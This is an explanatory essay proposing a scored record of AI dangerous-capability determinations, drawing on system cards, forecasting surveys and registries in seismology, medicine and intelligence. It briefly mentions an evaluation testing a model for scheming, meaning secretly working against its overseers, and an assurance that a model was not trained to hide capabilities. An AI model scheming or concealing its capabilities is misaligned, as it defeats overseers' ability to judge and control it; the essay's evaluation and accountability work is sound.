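# Keeping a scored record of AI dangerous-capability determinations

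## What is a dangerous-capability determination, and what would keeping score add?

A dangerous-capability determination is a dated judgement, by an AI developer or an outside evaluator, on whether a named AI model can help cause severe harm. Developers of the most capable models make these determinations before release, and the result settles how strong the model's safeguards must be. Most determinations concern three abilities: helping people build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and automating AI research. The developer normally publishes its determination, or call, in a system card, the safety report released with a new model.

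The practice dates from 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that also tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, nine of which set capability thresholds. These policies have become a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. But developers rarely attach a probability to a determination, and nobody systematically checks how past ones turned out.

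### From a written threshold to a judgement

A determination starts from a capability threshold, a written description of a dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards once an AI system reaches it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, so not every impressive skill qualifies.

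Most thresholds are written descriptions rather than test scores. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of a known type. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Footnotes specify that the weapon must threaten consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, that the experts number perhaps a few hundred, and that "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, as quoted by METR, also has a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Fixed dates matter for scoring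 a determination later, because a threshold that compared each model with the tools the public already had would rise every year.

The next step is testing. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, written for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common approaches. The one that takes the least work is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model scores consistently lower, testing can stop. A bottleneck assessment tests the model for one skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts believe is an obstacle for attackers trying to cause serious harm. In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless version of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without, and the evaluator compares their results.

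A low score on any of these tests means little unless the evaluator has worked to get a high one. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, fine-tuning, repeated attempts and computing budget. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety training made the model refuse some of the biology tasks, so the company took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without that training. Even that version occasionally refused. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could do with better elicitation. This gap can only lead evaluators to underestimate a model's capability.

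Testers also have little time. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release, received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received updated versions of the model partway through testing.

Finally, people make the determination. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They have no formula for turning evaluation scores into that decision. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

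### Three kinds of call

The simplest determination is that a model has reached the threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the company's two levels. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

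A below-threshold call is a determination that a model has not reached the level described. Anthropic made one when it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. These calls carry the most risk if they are wrong, because the developer may release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs. But a developer can still restrict a model it places below the threshold, as Anthropic did by limiting access to some of Mythos 5.1's sensitive biology capabilities.

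A finding of "cannot rule it out" falls between the two. The developer has no proof that the model has reached the threshold but also no grounds for confidence that it hasn't, so it applies the stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology, for example, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic handles CB-1 the same way.

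A single system card can mix these calls, and its wording does not always distinguish them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company is "treating" three models as High in cybersecurity and biology, and that none of them reaches High in AI self-improvement, its category for AI that speeds up AI research. The word "treating" alone does not show whether OpenAI believes the models reached High or only could not rule it out.

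Precautionary calls are hard to score because the developer commits to safeguards without claiming that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic notes that it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed the threshold when the safeguards are already in place, which is a reasonable use of a safety team's time. But treating "cannot rule it out" as a prediction that the model had crossed the threshold would make cautious developers look inaccurate, while ignoring these calls would let developers avoid being scored on their hardest cases. Developers could avoid both problems by stating a probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

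### The inability argument

Every below-threshold call rests on an inability argument, the claim that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, contrast this with two other arguments a developer might offer: a control argument, that existing safeguards stop the model from doing harm, and a trustworthiness argument, that the model could do harm but will consistently behave well. Inability is the simplest of the three, and for some years developers relied on it heavily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were far enough from the thresholds, but otherwise required it to put the necessary safeguards in place first.

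Goemans and colleagues lay out the argument in steps, using cyberattacks as their example. The developer starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then picks the easiest ways it might cause harm, reasoning that a model that cannot manage these is unlikely to manage harder ones. For example, a non-expert might use the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks that a laboratory can run safely, such as "capture the flag" hacking exercises. If the model cannot help the non-expert match the next tier of attacker on those tasks, the developer infers that it cannot do so in the real world.

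Each step needs an assumption, and Goemans and colleagues ask developers to write down the reasons the assumption might fail, which they call defeaters. The step from proxy to reality is an obvious place to look for defeaters. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than people with only the internet. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found that access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on completing a multi-stage procedure. Testing only the writing would have overestimated the danger, while poor elicitation leads to underestimating it.

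The argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability is strong while the model fails the tests, because few people will worry about the hard version of a task if the model cannot do the easy one. A pass is much less informative. It removes a piece of evidence for inability but doesn't prove that the model has reached the threshold, since the test is usually easier than the real task. The evaluator can then build a harder test or explain what the model still lacks, and that explanation is a matter of judgement.

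On two long virology tasks that Anthropic uses for CB-1, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 mark for notable capability. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In an exercise relevant to both CB-1 and CB-2, teams of biologists and specialists in using AI designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell which teams included plant-disease experts.

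Anthropic's reasons for placing the model below CB-2 were mostly qualitative: weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Human ratings supported the decision, as no expert rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist. But the panel was small and its members disagreed. Of three chemists who rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0.

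The determination may well be right. Two months later, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the card for the model's successor and agreed that the successor also fell short of CB-2. But he asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and said such assessments ultimately come down to "vibes" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

### Mistaken calls and overtaken calls

Evidence of a dangerous ability may turn up a few months after an evaluator determines that a model is below the threshold. The determination was an error only if the model could already do the dangerous thing at the time and the evaluator missed it. If a newer model or a newly invented technique later made the ability possible, the determination was still correct when the evaluator made it.

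OpenAI's ratings for AI self-improvement illustrate the difference. In July 2026, it rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra's rating doesn't show that the July ratings were wrong, because that would take evidence about GPT-5.6 itself.

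New techniques make a harder case, because the model stays the same. The call was mistaken if the technique was already available on the day and the evaluator did not use it, and overtaken if the technique was invented afterwards. One objection is that the ability was in the model all along and an attacker will not care when the technique appeared. This is right as a point about safety, and it matters most for models whose files anyone can download, since the developer cannot take those back. CSIS accordingly recommends a fresh assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. A new assessment protects the public from what the model can do now, while marking down the old one is a verdict on how well the evaluators used the means they had.

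A scorekeeper who merged the two would be measuring the speed of AI progress, since almost every below-threshold call would eventually look wrong. But an evaluator who is allowed to decide afterwards which refutations count can describe every one as an unforeseeable advance. The line between the two therefore has to be written down before anyone knows the outcome.

### The four parts of a scored record

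A scored record would have four parts: an entry written when the determination is made, a resolution of whether it was correct, a score, and some use of the accumulated scores. An invented example can illustrate all four.

Suppose a company called Larkfield finishes a model, L4, on 1 March. Larkfield's threshold is the ability to take over a defended corporate network without human guidance. L4 fails in all 20 attempts on a replica of such a network, and Larkfield makes a below-threshold call. The entry records the date, the exact version of the model, the text of the threshold, the elicitation Larkfield used, and Larkfield's 10 per cent estimate of the chance that L4 does meet the threshold. It also includes resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance for what later evidence would show the call right or wrong. The call counts as wrong if, within a resolution window of twelve months,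 an independent team gets the same version of L4 to break into the replica in at least 5 of 20 attempts, using only methods public by 1 March and an agreed computing budget.

In August a university group tests L4 with a set of tools that has been public since January. The model succeeds in 7 of 20 attempts, within the budget. The entry is then scored as a refuted call, which is a below-threshold call that later evidence shows was wrong under its own criteria. If only Larkfield's next model had succeeded, or if the group had needed a technique published in June, the entry would have stood and Larkfield would have owed the public a new determination.

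One simple scoring method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the model met the threshold and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Larkfield's 10 per cent scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 because the model met the threshold, and would have scored (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it had not. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25 either way. The formula is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe.

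One bad score proves little, because someone who puts the chance of being wrong at 10 per cent should be wrong about one time in ten. The record becomes useful as entries accumulate. If Larkfield has made 20 such calls at 10 per cent each, about 2 refutations would show good calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the record shows 5 refutations, the base rate of error for its calls is 25 per cent. That figure is rough with so few cases, but it is a reason to widen the margin on the next call or ask outsiders to check it.

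A system card contains far more evidence about a model than any such entry could, but it usually lacks a claim that someone can later score. Anthropic holds its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and a reader cannot tell whether that means a 2 per cent chance of error or 30. Under its policy, Anthropic promises to grade itself openly on its goals for improving safeguards, and it must review changed safeguards, missed goals and decisions to use new models internally in its regular risk reports. Neither commitment includes checking old capability judgements against later evidence. With a scored record, a reader who saw "does not cross the threshold" in a new card could look up how often the same company had written that before and how often it had been wrong.

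## Has anyone proposed or built such a record?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to run a public registry that logs capability determinations with probabilities and scores them later. Researchers have proposed parts of one, and several groups grade predictions about AI or keep dated lists of tests. Seismologists, medical researchers and intelligence analysts have kept comparable records for years.

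### Proposals for developers

Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post on GovAI's research blog, comes closest to a plan for scoring developers. People use a model in far more varied conditions after release than any test covers, so a developer needs to know how well its test results generalise. Chan suggests checking this by having the developer forecast results it has not yet seen.

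In Chan's example, a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a model. The regulator builds new tests, similar to the developer's own but with more varied inputs. The developer's staff work under supervision so that they cannot run these tests on the model. They read a detailed description of each test and predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed. The regulator then compares their predictions with the results. If the developer does little better than guessing, the regulator might demand more evaluations, require closer monitoring or block the release.

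The answers would come quickly, since the regulator can run the tests itself. But the score would measure only how well the developer predicts other tests. If the regulator's elicitation were as weak as the developer's, the developer could get a perfect score by correctly predicting that the model would fail, and still be wrong about what the model can do. Chan also suggests that running more tests might be a simpler way to gain confidence, and that scoring individual developers would reveal little if everyone predicts badly.

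In a second proposal, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts. Under one item, the developer states what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, it must also say whether it registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. In the sample text, an imaginary developer gives the British and American AI institutes five conditions before testing starts, such as a 30-point improvement in what novices can do. The model moves up a risk tier if the results meet at least three. Another item covers how much the model might improve with better elicitation over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if anyone will be able to download it.

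These items would make up much of an entry in a scored record. However, the conditions mostly concern tests the developer is about to run, so they settle the matter before release, and the standard does not require anyone to check back a year later.

Three developers' reports from spring 2025 did not meet even this request. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard, and found that none gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic published marks for individual tests but did not explain how they would combine into a different verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, and ask only for an indicative list of conditions,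 which the developer could revise. Three reports that predate the standard are weak evidence about current practice, but Mowshowitz's question about what score would have triggered CB-2 suggests that the gap remains.

Pre-registration, publishing a method before collecting the results, is still "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", according to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026). It is feasible even for models that do not exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 models, registered its full protocol on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models released afterwards. It also fixed in advance the rules for which future models would count. The study examined the misuse of statistics rather than dangerous capabilities, but an evaluator could register a capability test in the same way.

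### Putting assumptions and confidence on paper

Barnett and Thiergart proposed in 2024 that regulators require developers to declare and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. A developer might assume that it has considered every serious route to harm, that its proxy tasks resemble the real ones and that it elicited the model's capabilities well enough. A list of these assumptions would help a scorekeeper work out why a determination failed, but it contains no forecast to score.

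Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify how confident a reader could be in the conclusion of the cyber inability argument that Goemans and colleagues had laid out. They worked on a small fragment with seven components, all of which have to hold. If the components are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the confidence in each. An overall confidence of 95 per cent then requires about 99.3 per cent in every component, while 95 per cent in each would give only about 70 per cent overall. Dividing a total doubt of 5 per cent equally among the seven components gives almost the same requirement, with about 0.7 per cent doubt allowed in each.

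Barrett and colleagues expect developers would find 99.3 per cent very hard to reach, especially for claims about uncertain future events. A full safety argument also has many more components. Several independent lines of support for the same claim might make the target easier to reach. They suggest using a panel of language models instead of human experts to estimate the individual probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but a panel can make the same mistake every time.

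They also give the example of a weather forecaster who has predicted sunshine many times and been wrong once in 20. If the past is a fair guide, the forecaster can be 95 per cent confident in the next prediction of sunshine. AI developers have no such history of checked judgements.

### Forecasts that outsiders have scored

Outsiders have already put probabilities on OpenAI's determinations. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the website AI Digest ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and kept answers from 421 people. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings by the end of 2025.

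Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports median forecasts of 60 per cent for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the same rise in model autonomy, and 30 per cent for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. The fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

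Under the squared-error formula from Larkfield's example, the three medians score 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of about 0.26. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent every time, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. The survey shows that a capability determination can be an ordinary forecasting question, with a probability, a deadline and a ranking of the people who answered.

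But OpenAI's own announcements settled the questions, so the survey measured how well people predicted OpenAI's decisions, not whether those decisions were correct. If OpenAI had wrongly kept a rating at low, forecasters who predicted that would have scored well. Some respondents considered the company's incentives, and Epoch AI suggests they overestimated how reluctant OpenAI would be to report an increase.

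The forecasting site Metaculus also hosted the autonomy question, as *OpenAI flags medium AI model autonomy risk by 2025*, and six forecasters answered it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, helped AI Digest run another survey for 2026 (*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*). Its questions covered benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and uplift, meaning how much AI helps its users.

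An earlier tournament scored forecasts of what AI models could do rather than what companies would announce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with results on three AI benchmarks. Domain experts had given the actual outcomes probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, had given them 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent. A good record in general forecasting therefore does not guarantee good forecasts about AI.

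A scored record's results also depend on how its entries are selected. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 12 prominent public predictions about AI. Five had been settled by August 2026, and only one of those had come true. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20 per cent success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. A record of capability determinations could give a meaningful base rate only if it included every determination, however dull.

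### Lists, trackers and report cards

METR publishes a dated list of its evaluations of AI models. The list has 15 entries from March 2023 to September 2026 and includes whether the developer took part in each evaluation. Twelve were partnerships, and the other three, of Chinese models, had no company involvement. The list would be a useful starting point for a registry because it already records who tested which model and when. It does not include probabilities or later verdicts on whether the evaluations proved correct.

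The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, has much more data, with 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks, and keeps a public log of changes. However, its headline biology and chemistry figures measure safeguards. For example, a single attack has a 2.9 per cent chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards. A model that could provide a great deal of information about weapons can still have a low figure if it reliably refuses to do so, so these figures cannot show whether a determination about what the model could do without its safeguards was right.

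*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a way to label each published test score with who reported it and whether anyone else also reported it. The label would help a scorekeeper spot determinations based only on the developer's numbers.

Other outsiders grade the companies' documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria to measure the quality of their promises. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman set up a website to examine the companies' capability claims, and described it in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* as nearly the only analysis of its kind. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he objects that companies rarely say what results would change their minds. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with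 known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew they could not already do so. A critic can make this objection on the day a report appears, but it takes longer to find out whether the company's determination was right.

Databases of AI accidents would miss most wrong determinations. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note that the AI Incident Database holds more than 2,000 reports but covers only tangible harms from systems in use. If a developer wrongly placed a model below a capability threshold and nobody misused the model, the error would never appear there. Kolt and colleagues want developers to report their risk assessments, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities to governments, independent experts and one another. Developers who contributed nothing would receive nothing from their competitors. Developers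 would then share information they now keep private, but the proposal does not include scoring it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and came third in the 2025 survey, doubts that the field is ready to verify claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra thinks the field first needs far more published evidence. Outsiders could then "evaluate the evaluators" by checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which would make overly friendly evaluators easier to spot. Confidential material limits such checks. For example, in its report on a recent incident, METR explained its methods but left out the prompts and code.

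Cotra's objection is a good reason not to score existing statements as if they were forecasts. It is weaker against a record that requires precise claims from the start, because a developer that has to state a probability and name a test can't be vague. Publishing evidence lets readers spot bad reasoning straight away, but scoring can reveal reasoning that looked sound to everyone and was still wrong.

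None of these efforts combines a developer's own probability with a later check on the model:

| Effort | What it records | Probability? | What settles it | Score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan's proposal | Predictions of unseen tests | No | Running the tests | Yes |
| Standard by McCaslin and colleagues | Results that would change a conclusion | No | Tests before release | No |
| Method of Barrett and colleagues | Confidence in a safety claim | Yes | Nothing | No |
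| Survey analysed by Epoch AI | Outsiders' forecasts of OpenAI's ratings | Yes | OpenAI's announcements | Yes |
| METR's list | Dated evaluations | No | Nothing | No |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Test results | No | Nothing | No |

### Earthquake forecasts

Seismologists used to test most earthquake models on past data, which the modellers had already seen. To get a fairer test, the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models working group ran a five-year experiment in California from January 2006. It fixed the region, the minimum magnitude of 4.95, the source of the earthquake data and the scoring methods in advance. Seismologists submitted 17 long-term forecasts, and 31 earthquakes qualified. Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues reported in 2013 that the best forecast came from a model based on the locations of past earthquakes, including very small ones.

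The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) has continued this work since 2007 and by 2018 had testing centres on four continents. Modellers submit their software to a centre, which runs it and scores the forecasts. This keeps modellers from adjusting a forecast after an earthquake.

An AI registry could copy CSEP's fixed rules and independent custody, but not the way it gets its answers. Instruments in California detect a magnitude 5 earthquake whether or not anyone cares about the forecast, while an AI capability can stay hidden until someone looks for it. A year without such earthquakes is therefore evidence about a forecast, but a year without contrary evidence after a below-threshold call may only mean that nobody tried to prove the call wrong.

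### Clinical trial registries

Medical researchers began registering trials to stop investigators from hiding failed trials or changing their measure of success after seeing the data. The US government opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish new trials that investigators had not registered at the start.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration is a plausible reason for the drop, but a before-and-after comparison cannot prove it. Ordinary care also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit.

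Registration did not stop investigators from changing their measures either. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) checked 323 published trials and found that only 147 were adequately registered. In 46 of those, the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. Anyone could have found these differences, but only by comparing each paper with its registration.

The most useful feature of trial registries for AI is the public entry made before the result, which lets outsiders notice a changed criterion or a missing outcome. The journals also showed that registration spreads when something valuable depends on it. But trial investigators have already planned and paid for the measurement that will answer their question, while a developer that makes a below-threshold call has usually finished its main round of testing. An AI registry would therefore have to arrange the follow-up itself. Trial registries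 also do not ask investigators for the probability that a treatment will work, so they offer no model for scoring.

### Scored intelligence forecasts

Intelligence analysts, much like people assessing whether an AI has dangerous capabilities, weigh incomplete evidence and write a judgement for someone who has to act on it. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports, using numerical probabilities that the analysts had assigned to their statements. The forecasts accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

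The analysts' main fault was hedging more than their accuracy justified, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. This pattern became visible only across many scored forecasts, which suggests that a record of AI determinations might reveal too much caution as well as too little.

The Canadian example shows that experts can routinely attach numbers to written judgements without turning their reports into statistical exercises. However, an AI developer that releases a few models a year would need decades to make 1,514 judgements. A developer is also less independent of the result than the analysts, who were forecasting events abroad that they did not control. Its product release depends on the determination, and it decides how much access outsiders get to test the product.

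## What should each entry record, and who should see it?

An entry should contain enough information for an outsider to judge a year later whether the determination was correct, without asking the developer what it meant. Developers already publish much of this information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which covers a coding model, is a useful example because it is detailed in some places and omits needed information in others.

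### The fields

The entry has to identify the exact version of the model. Otherwise a developer can answer any refutation by saying that the outside testers used a different version, and people can treat an updated model as cleared when only the earlier version was. OpenAI gave its outside testers a locked checkpoint, a saved copy of the model that no longer changes. The entry should also state who will keep a copy of the tested version so that it can be retested. When METR (2026) revised its measurements with a larger set of tasks, it covered only 14 of 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

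Each entry also needs the full wording of the threshold on the day of the determination. OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity describes a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter to attackers. OpenAI's advisers suggested considering other routes to harm. If the company expands the definition to include them, a scorer who has only the word "High" will judge an old determination by the new standard.

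The probability is the chance that the model actually meets the threshold. Developers could easily record a different number, such as the chance that they will later change the model's rating or that an outsider will prove them wrong, but those chances depend on company policy and how thoroughly anyone checks.

The elicitation field records tools, attempts, computing budget, fine-tuning and whether the safeguards were on. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, by condensing its earlier work, which OpenAI calls compaction. OpenAI gave the model up to 10 context windows in its own hacking tests and found it clearly stronger than earlier models. Irregular, a security company that tested the same version, had little time to experiment with compaction. In its tests the model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of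 the 6 hard ones, slightly worse than the older GPT-5, which had solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. The tests differed in other ways, so compaction may not explain the whole disagreement. But a reader who saw only one result, with no note of the method, could not tell why the other differed.

The number of attempts matters because later testers need it to tell whether their own result is better. On hacking challenges, OpenAI counted a success if any of the model's 12 attempts succeeded. On a test of flaws in web applications, it measured success on a single attempt to see whether the model was consistent. Safeguards can also change a result. The model refused every question in one biology test, so the test did not measure its knowledge. In another, it scored 77 per cent, against 80 per cent for the experts' consensus answers, and would have beaten the experts if OpenAI had counted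 its refusals as successes.

Outside evaluators should list any assurances they relied on. METR's assessment of the same model relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that the company had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or trained the model to hide relevant information. If that assurance later proved false, the entry would show that the error came from the assurance and not from METR's tests.

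The resolution window needs a last day. Without one, nobody can ever score a below-threshold call as correct, because a refutation might still arrive.

Resolution criteria have to name the test and the method of analysis, since either can change the answer. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut would lower an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes to about 4 hours 16 minutes and reverse the verdict on a 5-hour threshold. The choice of tasks can change the estimate even more. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours on all its tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on those it had kept private.

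Finally, the entry should record who signed the determination and who disagreed. OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group judged the High cybersecurity criteria "not met", but gave no names, votes or individual estimates. A group figure of 10 per cent could come from six people who all said 10, or from five who said 2 and one who said 50, and that one person may have noticed something the others missed. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires American intelligence analysts to bring significant differences in judgement to their readers' attention. Recording individual estimates also lets a scorekeeper find out who judges well, as the Canadian study did when it compared senior and junior analysts.

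### Turning words into numbers

Developers usually express doubt in words. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, the American intelligence officer Sherman Kent described the right order of work: analysts decide how likely an attack is, and then look for language that conveys exactly that judgement. ODNI has since fixed what the language should mean:

| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
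| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Applying this scale to a system card can give odd results. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of it, and concluded that the model was "likely not capable of causing catastrophic harm" in this way. On ODNI's scale, "likely not" leaves at least a 20 per cent chance that it was capable. Apollo probably meant a much lower chance, but a scorekeeper cannot know how much lower.

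Readers interpret probability words differently even when an official scale defines them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. With words alone, the readers' ranges overlapped with ODNI's by 32 per cent on average. A link to the official table raised the overlap only to 39 per cent, as fewer than half of those given the link opened it. Putting the numbers in brackets beside the words raised it to 66 per cent. Readers also disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely", which is a problem for below-threshold determinations because they mostly require the negative phrases.

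Experts also disagree about what probability words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional avalanche forecasters put "likely" anywhere from 8 to 64 out of 100, and "very likely" anywhere from 28 to 90.

Statements about confidence are harder still to convert. ODNI tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because the two mean different things. An analyst can be highly confident that the chance of something is 30 per cent. An entry can give the probability in one field and a sentence on the quality of the evidence in another. The second field helps explain the analyst's confidence. Some intelligence estimates have left confidence language unexplained, including, according to the National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes.

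Old statements can still become entries if enough people read them independently. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues extracted 237 predictions from 14 published documents on international politics. Several readers wrote down the probability they thought each document expressed, ignoring their own opinions. Other people, who had not seen the documents, then judged whether each event had happened. The readers agreed fairly well, although one reader's estimates averaged 71 per cent and another's 62. The judges reached usable verdicts on 187 of the predictions.

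This method keeps forecasters from reinterpreting their own words to fit the outcome, whether deliberately or not. Lehner and colleagues expect forecasters to remember "fair chance" as a low probability if the event did not happen and a high one if it did. Independent readers have no reason to do that. But the score then partly reflects the readers' interpretation, so this method is a poor substitute for asking the forecaster for a probability at the time.

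### Two published statements as entries

In December 2025 METR wrote that it "would be surprised" if further investigation showed that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon above 20 hours. A month earlier, METR had argued that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short to pose the dangers it was assessing, such as AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The remark therefore amounts to a judgment that the model was below the danger threshold, with some margin.

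To find patients who may need end-of-life care, doctors ask themselves whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year. In *An online international comparison of palliative care identification in primary care*, White, Oostendorp and colleagues (2021) asked 250 general practitioners to answer this question for up to 20 invented cases and to estimate the probability of death in each. On average, the doctors consistently said they would not be surprised once they put the chance of death above about 50 per cent, but individuals varied widely. More than half answered both yes and no within the same range of probabilities.

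Actual deaths suggest a much lower number. Gupta, Burgess and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, pooled 56 groups with 68,829 patients. When clinicians said they would be surprised if a patient died, about 11 per cent of those patients died. The figure depends on how ill the patients are. It was 14 per cent for senior doctors and 17 per cent for trainees in *Observational study of agreement between attending and trainee physicians*, where 38 per cent of the patients with known outcomes died within a year.

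METR's own statistics suggest a lower probability. It estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR produced the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks (METR, 2026), so about 2.5 per cent of the resampled estimates would lie above the upper end. Because resampling leaves out some sources of error, 2.5 per cent is a reasonable low estimate of the probability that the true figure exceeds 20 hours, not an exact one. An entry of 10 per cent lies between that estimate and the doctors' record.

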